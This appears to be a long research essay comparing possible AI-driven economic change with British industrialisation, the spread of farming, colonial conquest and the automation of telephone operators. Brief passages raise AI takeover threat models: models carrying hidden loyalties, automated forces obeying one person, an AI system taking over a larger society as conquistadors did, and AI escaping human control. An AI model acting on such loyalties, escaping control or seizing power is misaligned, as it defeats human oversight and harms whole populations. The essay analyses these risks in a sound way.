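Poor people in foreign countries cannot vote in rich ones and have little prospect of gaining that right. They are often in greater need than the poor in rich countries, yet rich countries give them well under 1 per cent of national income in aid. This suggests that people without political power receive some help out of compassion, but not much. However, if a country's income per person grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of its income would be enough to pay everyone there today's average income, so even weak compassion might prevent destitution.

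Trammell and Ho are right that a person can be of no economic use and still receive support, but this may not be true of a whole population. Today's pensioners live on the output of workers whom the state needs, and there has never been a democracy in which the state needed almost nobody's labour.

### Could voters stop the boom first?

Voters might act before they become powerless. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell asks whether democracies would prevent explosive growth. Workers have already won limits on automation by striking while their employers still needed them. American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months.

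Andy Hall of Stanford's Hoover Institution expects a wider backlash once unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and people clearly blame AI, according to *AIPolitics 15*, Saunders's commentary on Hall's May 2026 essay. In past elections, the governing party's share of the vote fell by about one point for each extra point of unemployment. In an extract that appears in Reason's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall cites a warning by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that unemployment could rise much further, to 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

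The backlash had hardly begun when Hall wrote. Fortune (2025) reported signs of it in the American elections of November 2025, but in a Fox poll the following spring, fewer than 1 per cent of respondents named anything related to AI as their main concern.

If Hall is right about the threshold, voters would turn against AI while most people still had jobs and could still strike. On Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, that is the time to demand lasting power, because promises of future payments will lose their force once strikes no longer work. Hall is scornful of the social contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have drafted. According to Saunders, he thinks affected people have to extract such a settlement from the powerful, and that an offer made before they have organised is not binding.

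Voters may still fail to stop the boom. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise for years before they collapse, so voters might be slow to get angry. Hall's ratio measures how voters punish the party in office, but the party that replaces it might be just as keen on growth. A backlash could also destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

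### What would tell the arguments apart

A fall in labour's share of income would fit all of these arguments, so it is more useful to watch who gains power as it falls. In gradual disempowerment, company directors and ministers also lose influence, because they approve decisions they no longer understand. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how complicated laws become.

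In the intelligence curse, owners and rulers stay in control and spend less on everyone else. Drago and Laine would look for a change in the sources of government revenue. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of British. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. But a government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a generous income would show the same shift. A better test is whether total spending per person on services and income support falls while the country gets richer. If it rises even where the state has little use for workers, Trammell and Ho's reply will look much stronger.

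Employment, tax receipts and school budgets could all look normal the day before a planned seizure of power. Investigators would have to find out who can change automated forces' instructions without anyone else's approval, whether those forces will obey one person, and whether independent auditors can search the models for hidden loyalties.

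## British industrialisation, 1760 to 1913

British workers had little political power when machinery began to spread, and very few could vote before 1867. But employers needed them throughout the nineteenth century, so Britain shows how people can fare when their labour is in demand but they have hardly any say in government.

### Two phases

Friedrich Engels described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845, at about the time wages started to rise. Allen (2009) called the preceding decades "Engels' pause". On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by about 0.6 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow.

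Owners of capital did much better. Their yearly return rose from around 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, and profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two fifths.

Allen explains both phases with the same mechanism. The new methods required a lot of capital. A cotton mill needed machines and an engine, and the people who moved to work in it needed houses and streets. Employers could not easily use more workers in place of equipment. In Allen's model, if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, capital per worker rises by only about 2 per cent. Capital therefore became scarce, and its owners could charge more for it.

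Workers saved almost nothing, whereas capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landlords about 14 per cent of their rents. Saving therefore grew with profits, and investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century, Britain had enough capital to equip the more productive workforce, and from then on wages rose with output.

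Allen set his model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860 only, yet it put the turning point at about the right date. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because investors no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers. But population grew about as fast after 1860 without holding wages down, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation.

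Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars with France, and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept bread expensive until 1846. Allen suggests these were incidental, since his model fits the record without them. That is a rather weak reason to dismiss them, because a model can match the dates even if it has the causes wrong.

### How historians measure a wage from 1800

No government office kept an index of wages or prices in 1800, so historians construct their own. They collect evidence of what employers paid in each trade and average it, weighting each trade by the number of people who worked in it. They then estimate the cost of a typical family's spending from surviving prices of goods such as bread, beer, clothing and rent. The real wage index is the wage index divided by the cost-of-living index. If money wages rise by 50 per cent and the cost of living by 40 per cent,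 real wages rise by 7 per cent. If the cost of living rises by only 35 per cent, real wages rise by 11 per cent, so a small error in prices can change the result a great deal.

Rents are one source of error. Gregory Clark, an economic historian with a more optimistic view of the period, based his estimates on newly let property. When prices are rising, new rents go up before old ones, so his series was well above average rents around 1800, even though both rose by about the same amount between 1770 and 1860. Allen (2007), in *Pessimism preserved*, combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's price index and an older one by Charles Feinstein, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's.

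Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that a typical working-class family was less than 15 per cent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

Daily wages also leave out how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, instead used payments to people hired by the year, and concluded that daily wages understate workers' earnings during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, their series rises by 35 per cent and Clark's by 46.5 per cent. If people earned more by working more days, their lives improved by less than their incomes did.

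### Whose share did profits take?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepted Allen's wage data but rejected his account of who gained. He first corrected the well-known comparison between a 12 per cent rise in wages and a 46 per cent rise in output per worker. The wage figure is Feinstein's. Allen's own index gives 18 per cent, and his method should give 39 per cent for output per worker. But the main dispute is about which prices to use.

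Historians should adjust wages for the cost of living to find out what workers could buy, but for the price of what the country produced to find out what share of income workers received. Suppose a mill sells 100 yards of cloth at £1 a yard and pays £60 in wages. With better machines, the same workers make 200 yards, the price falls to 10 shillings (half a pound), and wages are still £60. Labour's share is 60 per cent both times. But if the workers spend their wages on bread, and its price hasn't changed, their real wage hasn't changed either, and anyone who compared it with the doubled output would wrongly conclude that labour's share had halved. The gain went to the people who bought the cheaper cloth, and in Britain's case many of them lived abroad.

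Crafts therefore calculated

labour's share = (*w* / *p*) ÷ (*Y* / *L*)

where *w* is the money wage, *p* is the price of output and *Y*/*L* is real output per worker. He started from Allen's figure for 1800 and used newer estimates of output and its price. The middle column below repeats his calculation with the cost of living in place of output prices.

| Labour's share of income | Allen | Crafts's data with cost of living | Crafts |
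|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 58.1% | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 54.8% | 60.2% |

The choice of prices explains about three quarters of the gap between Allen's and Crafts's figures in 1840, but only about a third in 1860. Most of the rest seems to come from the newer data, in which output per worker grows more slowly.

Allen had anticipated part of the objection. He also calculated labour's share from money incomes, unadjusted for prices, and found a fall from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. However, Allen's later estimates, based on contemporary tables of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, put the share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts seems to have the better case on this point. In Crafts's account, profits grew from 17 per cent of income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860,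 but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. He kept his conclusion in the version published in 2022, where he tells economists to look elsewhere for an example of rapid automation sharply reducing labour's share.

Workers' purchasing power rose slowly. Even on Crafts's figures, the average worker's rose by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830, and by 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840. Crafts attributes this to slow progress rather than greedy owners. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

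Population growth had also tripled, from 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 to 1.13 per cent over the next fifty years. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) estimates that population growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, and therefore suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome. Some people nevertheless spent their whole working lives waiting for a rise in wages.

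### The hand-loom weavers

Some trades gained enormously while others collapsed, and Allen (2021) argues in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that this kept the average wage flat. Pay rose for builders and, eventually, for men in the mills, but fell for people who competed with machines. Cotton hand-loom weavers were the largest group to lose, and they made up a tenth of the male workforce in 1820.

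Machines had initially made weavers prosperous. From the 1780s, spinning mills produced so much cheap yarn that manufacturers needed several times as many people to weave it. A weaver earned 75 pence a week in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805 (there were 240 pence to the pound). By 1830 the weekly wage was back to 75 pence, although prices had risen since 1770.

Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives the numbers for the whole trade:

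| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | about 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Hand-loom weaving took forty years to decline from its peak to almost nothing. Pay fell before the number of jobs did. There were still nearly as many weavers in 1832 as in 1820, but their earnings had already collapsed. Most stayed because weaving was what they knew, and they accepted less for each piece as the price of cloth fell. Anyone tracking only the number of jobs would have noticed the danger about a decade late.

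Hand weavers' high pay also helped bring about the power loom, which ruined them. The first commercially successful model, built by William Horrocks in 1802, averaged 35 shuttle crossings a minute over the day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It was still worth using because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, paid women less than a male weaver earned, and used a separate machine to prepare the thread, which let one worker mind two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned as little relative to labourers as they had in 1770, a power loom would have needed to be about twice as fast to compete. Power looms did not reach that speed until around 1820.

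Linen weaving in Ulster offers some support for the idea that employers are most tempted to automate well-paid work. Wages there were so low that hand looms survived into the 1850s, and manufacturers turned to power looms only after famine and emigration had made labour scarce. The famine also changed a great deal else, so the effect of scarce labour is hard to isolate.

Hand-loom weaving declined too fast for the trade to have shrunk through retirement alone. If people work for forty years and nobody new joins, a trade loses about a quarter of its members in a decade. Hand-loom weaving lost two thirds of its members between 1835 and 1845. Many weavers moved to other hand trades, such as knitting stockings, where they pushed down the pay of people whose work machines had not yet taken over. In 1770 a building labourer in Lancashire and a hand-loom weaver earned similar amounts, but by the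 middle of the nineteenth century the labourer earned three to four times as much.

Women had lost their work earlier. Spinning had employed women in cottages all over England until the mills took it over, and many labourers' families never replaced the income. Lace-making followed. A woman with a pillow and pins could make five meshes of plain net a minute, while the steam-powered machines of the 1850s made 40,000. The price of a square yard of net fell from 100 shillings to sixpence.

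### Towns, children and hours

Wages leave out some of the worst effects of industrialisation. The population of Manchester rose from 75,000 in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871, and builders put up houses far faster than anyone laid drains. Slides from a 2018 event, the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*, include estimates of life expectancy at birth:

| | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---|---|
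| London | 36.0 years | 37.7 years |
| Large towns | 32.5 years | 33.0 years |
| Small towns | 35.3 years | 38.0 years |
| Countryside | 43.3 years | 46.5 years |
| England and Wales | 41.1 years | 41.2 years |

Life expectancy rose in every kind of place, but the national average hardly changed because so many people moved from the countryside to towns, where people died about ten years younger on average. Many of those who moved earned more, though part of the higher wage was in effect compensation for a shorter life.

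Heights are another clue, since children who are hungry or often ill grow less. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory, in *Height, Health and History* (1990), used army recruits' records and found that average height fell among men born between about 1825 and 1850. Other historians date the decline earlier. Recruits were volunteers, however, so their average height could also fall if better civilian jobs attracted the taller and healthier men.

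Children had always worked on farms and in cottages, but Jane Humphries's study of more than 600 working men's autobiographies found that boys started work younger as industry spread. In the 1851 census, more than a third of boys aged ten to fourteen had a job.

Adults probably worked longer too. Allen assumes that a hand-loom weaver worked five days a week, taking Monday off as well as Sunday, for eleven hours a day including meals. The mills ran for longer and set the pace of work. Allen notes evidence that the working year lengthened, but he does not adjust his figures for it. If hours rose, hourly pay did even worse than his index suggests.

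### Breaking machines

In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing stocking frames in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Luddites in Yorkshire and Lancashire attacked shearing frames and power looms the following year, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The stocking frame was already more than two centuries old, and the knitters objected less to the machine than to employers who used it to make shoddy stockings at low rates of pay. Power looms wove only about 1 per cent of cotton cloth in 1812, so they cannot have caused much of the weavers' distress. By 1826 they were destroying the hand weavers' trade. Crowds in Lancashire broke more than a thousand looms that year, but power looms continued to spread.

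The largest wave of machine-breaking took place on farms. Rioters who signed their threats "Captain Swing" burned farmhouses and destroyed threshing machines across the English countryside. A policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) counts 3,000 riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832, far more than in any other English unrest since 1700. Threshing grain by hand had been the main winter work in the countryside, and a machine driven by horses or water could do months of it in a few weeks.

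Historians had also blamed the riots on bad weather, the system of poor relief, and enclosure, in which landowners fenced off common land that labourers had used. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines helped cause the riots. They collected new data from farm advertisements in newspapers on where farmers had adopted the machines, and found more riots where there were more machines.

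Farmers with machines might have been harsher employers in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soil is good for wheat, the crop that farmers mainly threshed by machine, and riots cannot change the soil. Machines were still linked to more riots. This comparison would exaggerate the machines' effect if heavy soil made labourers poorer for some other reason, such as less work in winter.

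Riots were rarer where labourers could find other work. Machines had a larger effect on unrest where enclosure had already impoverished labourers. Voth told the American Economic Association that somebody will always set off unrest, so what needs explaining is the conditions that let it spread. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that for decades after the riots, farmers in the affected areas adopted less new technology and inventors there patented less. This finding deserves less weight because the published abstract omits it. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

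### How long reform took

Parliament did respond to industrialisation, but usually with a weak law first and an effective one a generation later.

| Problem | First step | Stronger step |
|---|---|---|
| Children in mills | 1802: limits on apprentices' hours, with no paid inspectors | 1833: no children under nine in most textile mills, and paid inspectors |
| Long hours | 1833: limits for children and teenagers | 1847: ten hours a day for women and teenagers in textile mills |
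| Trade unions | 1824: end of the outright ban | 1871 and 1875: legal status and peaceful picketing |
| The vote | 1832: mostly for middle-class men | 1867 and 1884: for many working men, first in towns and then in the countryside |
| Schools | 1833: a small state grant | 1870 and 1880: local school boards, then compulsory attendance |
| Poverty in old age | 1834: a harsher Poor Law, meant to push the poor into workhouses | 1908: state pensions |

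Weavers' pay had collapsed by 1830, but working men in the cotton towns could not vote in large numbers until the election of 1868, by which time the trade had gone. Parliament had rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, and a royal commission that reported in 1841 could do little more than advise them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. The Reform Act of 1832 came soon after the Swing riots, which fits the theory that elites share the vote when they fear revolt, but it did not give the vote to the labourers who had rioted.

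### What growth repaired and what politics repaired

The first rise in wages came mostly from economic growth. On Crafts's figures, average real wages rose by 22 per cent between 1840 and 1860, before working men had the vote or unions had secure legal protection. Politics helped a little, because the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 let in cheaper food. Allen treats the repeal and later imports of American grain as minor causes, and thinks capital accumulation would have raised wages without them.

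Life expectancy in large towns rose by only half a year between the 1810s and the 1860s, despite higher wages. Families with more money could buy better food, but they could not build sewers on their own, and clean water brought little benefit until a whole town had it. Mortality fell much more after councils built water and drainage systems later in the century. Historians still argue about how much of the improvement came from sanitation rather than better nutrition. Councils could afford the new systems partly because industry had made the country richer.

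Changes in child labour and schooling are harder to divide between economic and political causes. Better-paid parents needed their children's earnings less, and later machines reduced the need for small children's labour. Still, a mill owner who stopped employing children on his own would have given his competitors an advantage, whereas a law applied to all mill owners at once. Pensions were plainly political, since a labourer too old to work could not earn a wage, however high wages were.

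Growth and politics did little to help the weavers themselves. The recovery reached their children and grandchildren, many of whom worked in jobs that had not existed in 1820.

### At ten times the speed

If industrialisation had happened ten times as fast, the number of hand-loom weavers would have fallen from 240,000 to 10,000 in four years. The first factory inspectors started work thirteen years after the trade peaked, and working men got the vote 47 years after the peak. Unless Parliament had also acted faster, nearly all the weavers would have been gone before it passed any law with inspectors to enforce it.

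A faster transition could also help. The pause in wage growth that Allen describes lasted so long because Britain invested only about a tenth of its income. A richer economy that saved more might equip its workers within a few years. Wages would then rise sooner, but people would also have less time to change jobs.

More looms and engines eventually raised British wages because workers were needed to run them. In Allen's model, capital is almost useless without labour. Korinek's equation for an economy with AGI instead adds machines to the labour force, so building more of them has the same effect as population growth, which on Allen's account helped to hold British wages down. The British recovery is therefore no evidence that wages would recover after full automation.

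British workers' political gains depended on the need for their labour. In 1889 dockers brought the port of London to a halt and won a wage of sixpence an hour. They could do so because unloading ships still required human labour.

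## The adoption of farming and the conquest of weaker societies

British workers at least lived in the country that had the new machines. People who lost their land or markets to a better-equipped society often had no share in its growth and no say in how it used its power. Farming, the earlier of Hanson's two jumps in the pace of growth, raises a different worry because it spread across most of the world even though the first farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers before them.

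### Smaller bodies

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East, and people later invented it independently elsewhere. Early farmers left no written record of the change, so archaeologists look for signs of hunger and illness in skeletons. These signs include short stature, grooves in the tooth enamel, and small holes in the skull bone. The grooves and holes can form in childhood.

In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of regional studies, most of which reported more disease after people took up farming. Later researchers have usually found the same. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* reports that the frequency of enamel defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40 to 70 per cent when farming arrived. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods and went hungry when crops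 failed, and infections spread more easily in permanent settlements.

But height also depends on genes, and Europe's first farmers descended mainly from migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European hunter-gatherers had genes for tallness and that the height predicted from people's genes fell sharply when farming arrived. The farmers might have been short just because their ancestors were.

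Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tested this on 167 prehistoric Europeans with both DNA and long-bone measurements. They compared each person's height with the height predicted from their DNA. Relative to this prediction, people from the Neolithic, the first period of farming, were 3.8 cm shorter on average than the foragers before them. This gap gradually closed among later farmers.

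The sample included only 23 foragers and 46 Neolithic people, and the genetic scores explained just 8 per cent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for general ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could easily be chance (*P* = 0.12). They regard this as an overcorrection because it partly counts the same genes twice. An earlier study with a much larger sample found that average height hardly changed between the last foragers and the first farmers. But *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Early European farmers probably grew up in worse health than foragers, but how much worse is uncertain.

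Cemeteries are also a biased sample, because they hold only the dead of each age. Bone takes time to react to illness, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to a healthy person or to someone who died of their first infection. Archaeologists call this the osteological paradox. Suppose a disease strikes 100 children in each of two villages, and 20 survive in the first and 80 in the second. Only the survivors live long enough for the disease to mark their bones, so the second village will leave four times as many marked skeletons, although its children were hardier.

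The marks do seem to carry some information about health. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* reports that skull lesions in living people predict signs of how their immune systems work. But in Marciniak and colleagues' sample, 12 of 13 Bronze Age people had at least one mark of stress, compared with 14 of 18 Neolithic people, even though height had recovered by the Bronze Age. Only five foragers had skulls complete enough to check.

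### Why farming spread anyway

Farming could spread without making people healthier because it let families have more children. Settled mothers did not have to carry toddlers from camp to camp, and porridge let them wean babies earlier, so births could come closer together. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies but their population was growing. It suggests that their bodies may have put energy into reproduction at the expense of growth.

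Even a small difference in population growth is enough for farmers to outnumber foragers eventually. If a population of 1,000 foragers stays constant and one of 1,000 farmers grows by 0.1 per cent a year, there will be about 7,400 farmers after 2,000 years. By then the farmers cannot go back to foraging, because the wild food on their land would no longer feed them all.

The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first farmers got no more food from an hour's work than foragers did. With Jung-Kyoo Choi, he later argued that farming needed new property rules. Foragers usually share food, so someone who planted a field alone might have to share the harvest. Private property would have solved this, but it was hard to enforce for wild animals and scattered plants. In Bowles and Choi's model, farming and private property could therefore only take hold together, which would help explain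 why so few societies invented farming on their own.

Larger numbers also helped farmers in war. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* argues that frequent raids could favour larger groups and that farming sometimes made it easier for such groups to cooperate. A band of foragers could then have to choose between farming and losing its land to farmers, even if everyone would have been healthier if nobody had started farming.

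Grain was also easy to tax. The political scientist James Scott points out in *Against the Grain* (2017) that wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time and keep well, so a tax collector can measure the crop and take part of it. Cassava is harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground until they want to eat it. Rulers used grain to feed soldiers, who could capture more people to work the fields. The ease of taxing grain is a better explanation for the growth of states than for the origin of farming, since people farmed for thousands of years before the first states.

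### Inequality in house sizes

*The economics of early inequality* gives several reasons why mobile foragers tend to be equal. Everyone can use the land, nobody can store much food or own many things, and everyone can get weapons, which makes it hard for one person to dominate the rest.

The archaeologist Timothy Kohler and his colleagues (2017) estimated inequality from house sizes at more than 60 ancient sites. The Gini coefficient averaged about 0.17 among hunter-gatherers, 0.27 among small-scale cultivators and 0.35 in larger farming societies. House size is a rough guide to wealth, because a family can own land, herds or slaves and still live modestly. This makes the figures hard to compare with modern Gini coefficients for wealth.

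Inequality eventually rose further in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica. Kohler and his colleagues attribute the initial divergence to large domestic animals, because a family with oxen could farm far more land than one without. Bowles, Amy Bogaard and Mattia Fochesato likewise argue that inequality rose steeply once ox-drawn ploughs made land scarcer than labour. This is an early case of owners gaining from a substitute for human labour, although oxen still needed people to guide them.

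Kohler documented four periods of rising inequality among the ancient Pueblo people of the American Southwest, each of which ended in violence and greater equality. In *The roots of inequality* (2017), a press release from Washington State University, he warns that the United States could be inviting revolution or state collapse. Four episodes in one region are weak evidence for that warning, especially because drought helped drive people from Mesa Verde at the end of the fourth.

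### The Americas after 1492

Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million, by the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, to more than 100 million, by Henry Dobyns. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates to get a total of about 60 million, with a likely range of 45 to 78 million. They concluded that the population had fallen by about 90 per cent by 1600.

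The estimates differ so much because the Spanish made most of their counts decades after the first epidemics, and historians have to work backwards from them. If officials counted a million people in a region, the original population was 5 million if 80 per cent had already died, and 20 million if 95 per cent had.

Most historians think disease killed more people in the conquest of the Americas than anything else. Smallpox and measles were new there, so almost nobody had immunity. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac, and Hernán Cortés took the weakened city the following year. On Hispaniola, however, the native population collapsed from forced labour, hunger and violence, and perhaps from earlier, unidentified infections, before the first well-documented smallpox epidemic began in late 1518.

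The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci points to the Guaraní in the Jesuit missions of Paraguay, whose numbers grew for decades despite repeated epidemics. The missions gave them food and some protection from slave raiders. There is no reliable figure for the share of deaths caused by disease alone, because epidemics kill more people when the survivors have to work in mines instead of nursing the sick or bringing in the harvest.

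Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards at first, with steel weapons, guns and horses, but tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought beside him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2020 essay that such conquests show how a small group with somewhat better technology and strategy can take over a far larger society. This is a fair reply to the view that an AI system would need overwhelming strength from the start. But Kokotajlo chose conquests that succeeded, and epidemics helped the Spanish in both Mexico and Peru. He also cites the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, who had no such help. However, the Portuguese mostly seized ports and sea routes and left the great land empires alone.

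### Indian cloth

India was a major exporter of textiles in the early eighteenth century. By the middle of the nineteenth century, it had lost all of its export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain. In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) ask how much of this decline was due to conditions within India and how much to changes in world prices.

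In their account, India's weaving industry began to decline before British factories could undersell it. The Mughal Empire was breaking up and droughts were becoming more frequent, so grain became more expensive. Weavers spent much of their pay on food and needed higher money wages to live as before, which made Indian cloth less competitive. British mills caused most of the later decline, as machine-made yarn and cloth became much cheaper in the nineteenth century.

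*India and the great divergence*, by Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, also finds that India's decline began early. It estimates that Indian output per person was over 60 per cent of the British level in 1600 and less than 15 per cent in 1871. The gap widened partly because Britain grew, but Indian output per person also fell throughout the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Indian industrial output shrank slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

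The power loom also ruined hand weavers in Lancashire, but their children could look for work in the new mills nearby, whereas for Indian weavers the new jobs were on another continent. Indian families gained from cheaper cloth, as buyers everywhere did, but unlike Britain and the United States, Indians could not set their own trade policy. Britain had banned most printed cottons in 1721 to protect its manufacturers, and the United States put a tariff on imported cotton cloth in 1816. India's colonial rulers let British cloth in at low duties. It is uncertain whether a tariff would have saved the Indian industry.

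### Groups without the new technology

Japan was also far behind when American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Its government hired foreign engineers, bought machines and built a modern army and industry within a few decades. It could do so because it still governed itself and could copy what it lacked. A country without AI companies of its own might do the same if it could buy chips and run the systems itself. It would be in a much weaker position if it depended on a foreign company that could cut off access.

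The comparison with AI is too hopeful in one respect, because the owners of a fully automated economy would not need other people's labour. Spanish colonists needed native people to work in mines and fields, so the Crown had a financial reason to keep them alive, though it protected them badly. Settlers in much of North America wanted land more than native labour, and they drove native people off it.

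In other respects the comparison is too gloomy. AI systems would be a rival population only if they escaped human control or people gave them property and power of their own. Early farmers used their larger harvests to feed more children, whereas people in rich countries now tend to have small families. Citizens of a democracy can also tax the owners of its machines, but Indian weavers could not tax Lancashire mill owners. The history of conquest and lost industries is therefore most relevant to people in countries that own little of the new technology, because they cannot vote in the countries where its profits are made.

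### What survivors can learn from survival

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate how often the deadliest catastrophes happen, because only survivors can look back on them.

Suppose that in each period a planet has an even chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that nine out of ten eruptions kill everyone. Out of 1,100 planets, 550 have an eruption, and life survives on 55 of these. Survivors live on 605 planets, of which only one in eleven had an eruption. Survivors who took this as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption were fatal, no survivor would find one in their past, however common eruptions were.

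Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is strong evidence of a low eruption rate. If eruptions had an even chance of happening in each period, life would last 100 periods on only about one planet in 10<sup>26</sup>. If the chance were one in eleven, it would last that long on about one in 5,000. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the bias, so the frequency of eruptions in a long record is a good guide to their true rate. A Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth would infer from our geological record that deadly eruptions are rare, and Thomas sees no reason why a human with the same evidence should disagree.

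Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute how he treats the evidence of one's own existence, but he seems right that our species' survival for roughly 200,000 years is evidence about the risk of extinction from natural dangers. It supports a risk of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000 a year.

They are much weaker evidence about the risks of new technology, because for nearly all of that time nobody had any that could kill everyone. Humanity has also been through only two economic changes on the scale of farming and industry. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of extinction, the chance of surviving both would still have been 44 per cent. So even without any selection effect, surviving them is only weak evidence that the next such change will be safe.

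## Studies of sudden shocks: automation, imports and the end of communism

Causes are hard to establish from old skeletons and colonial population counts. Modern censuses, payrolls and death certificates allow better tests, because researchers can use them to follow individuals through a shock and compare them with similar people it didn't affect.

### Comparing those hit with those missed

Economists estimate how automation affects employment by comparing a town that has just automated with a similar town that has not. A national recession would reduce employment in both towns, so if employment falls by 6 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second, economists attribute the extra 4 percentage points to the machines. The method works only if employment in the two towns would otherwise have changed by about the same amount.

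The comparison also measures only the gap between the two towns. The gap would still be four points if the first town lost 2 per cent of its jobs and the second gained 2 per cent, perhaps because employers there hired people who had moved. An effect that is the same in every town doesn't show up. This matters when the conclusions are applied to AI, which could reach every town at about the same time.

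### The telephone operators

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which ran most of the network, replaced operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches across more than half of it. Smaller cities usually changed over all at once. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

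*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences in timing to study 2,845 cities, 261 of which had changed over by 1940. When a city changed over, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

Many telephone operators changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to find in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through family trees on a genealogy website and compared them with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators whose city had automated were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than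 the ones they would otherwise have had.

Women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, and more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

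The result for this later group is imprecise. Automation removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 per cent of all young women in the main sample. The best estimate is that their overall employment rose by 0.03 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The data therefore do not quite rule out that other employers replaced none of the lost jobs. The women's occupations also paid about 1 per cent less on average after the change.

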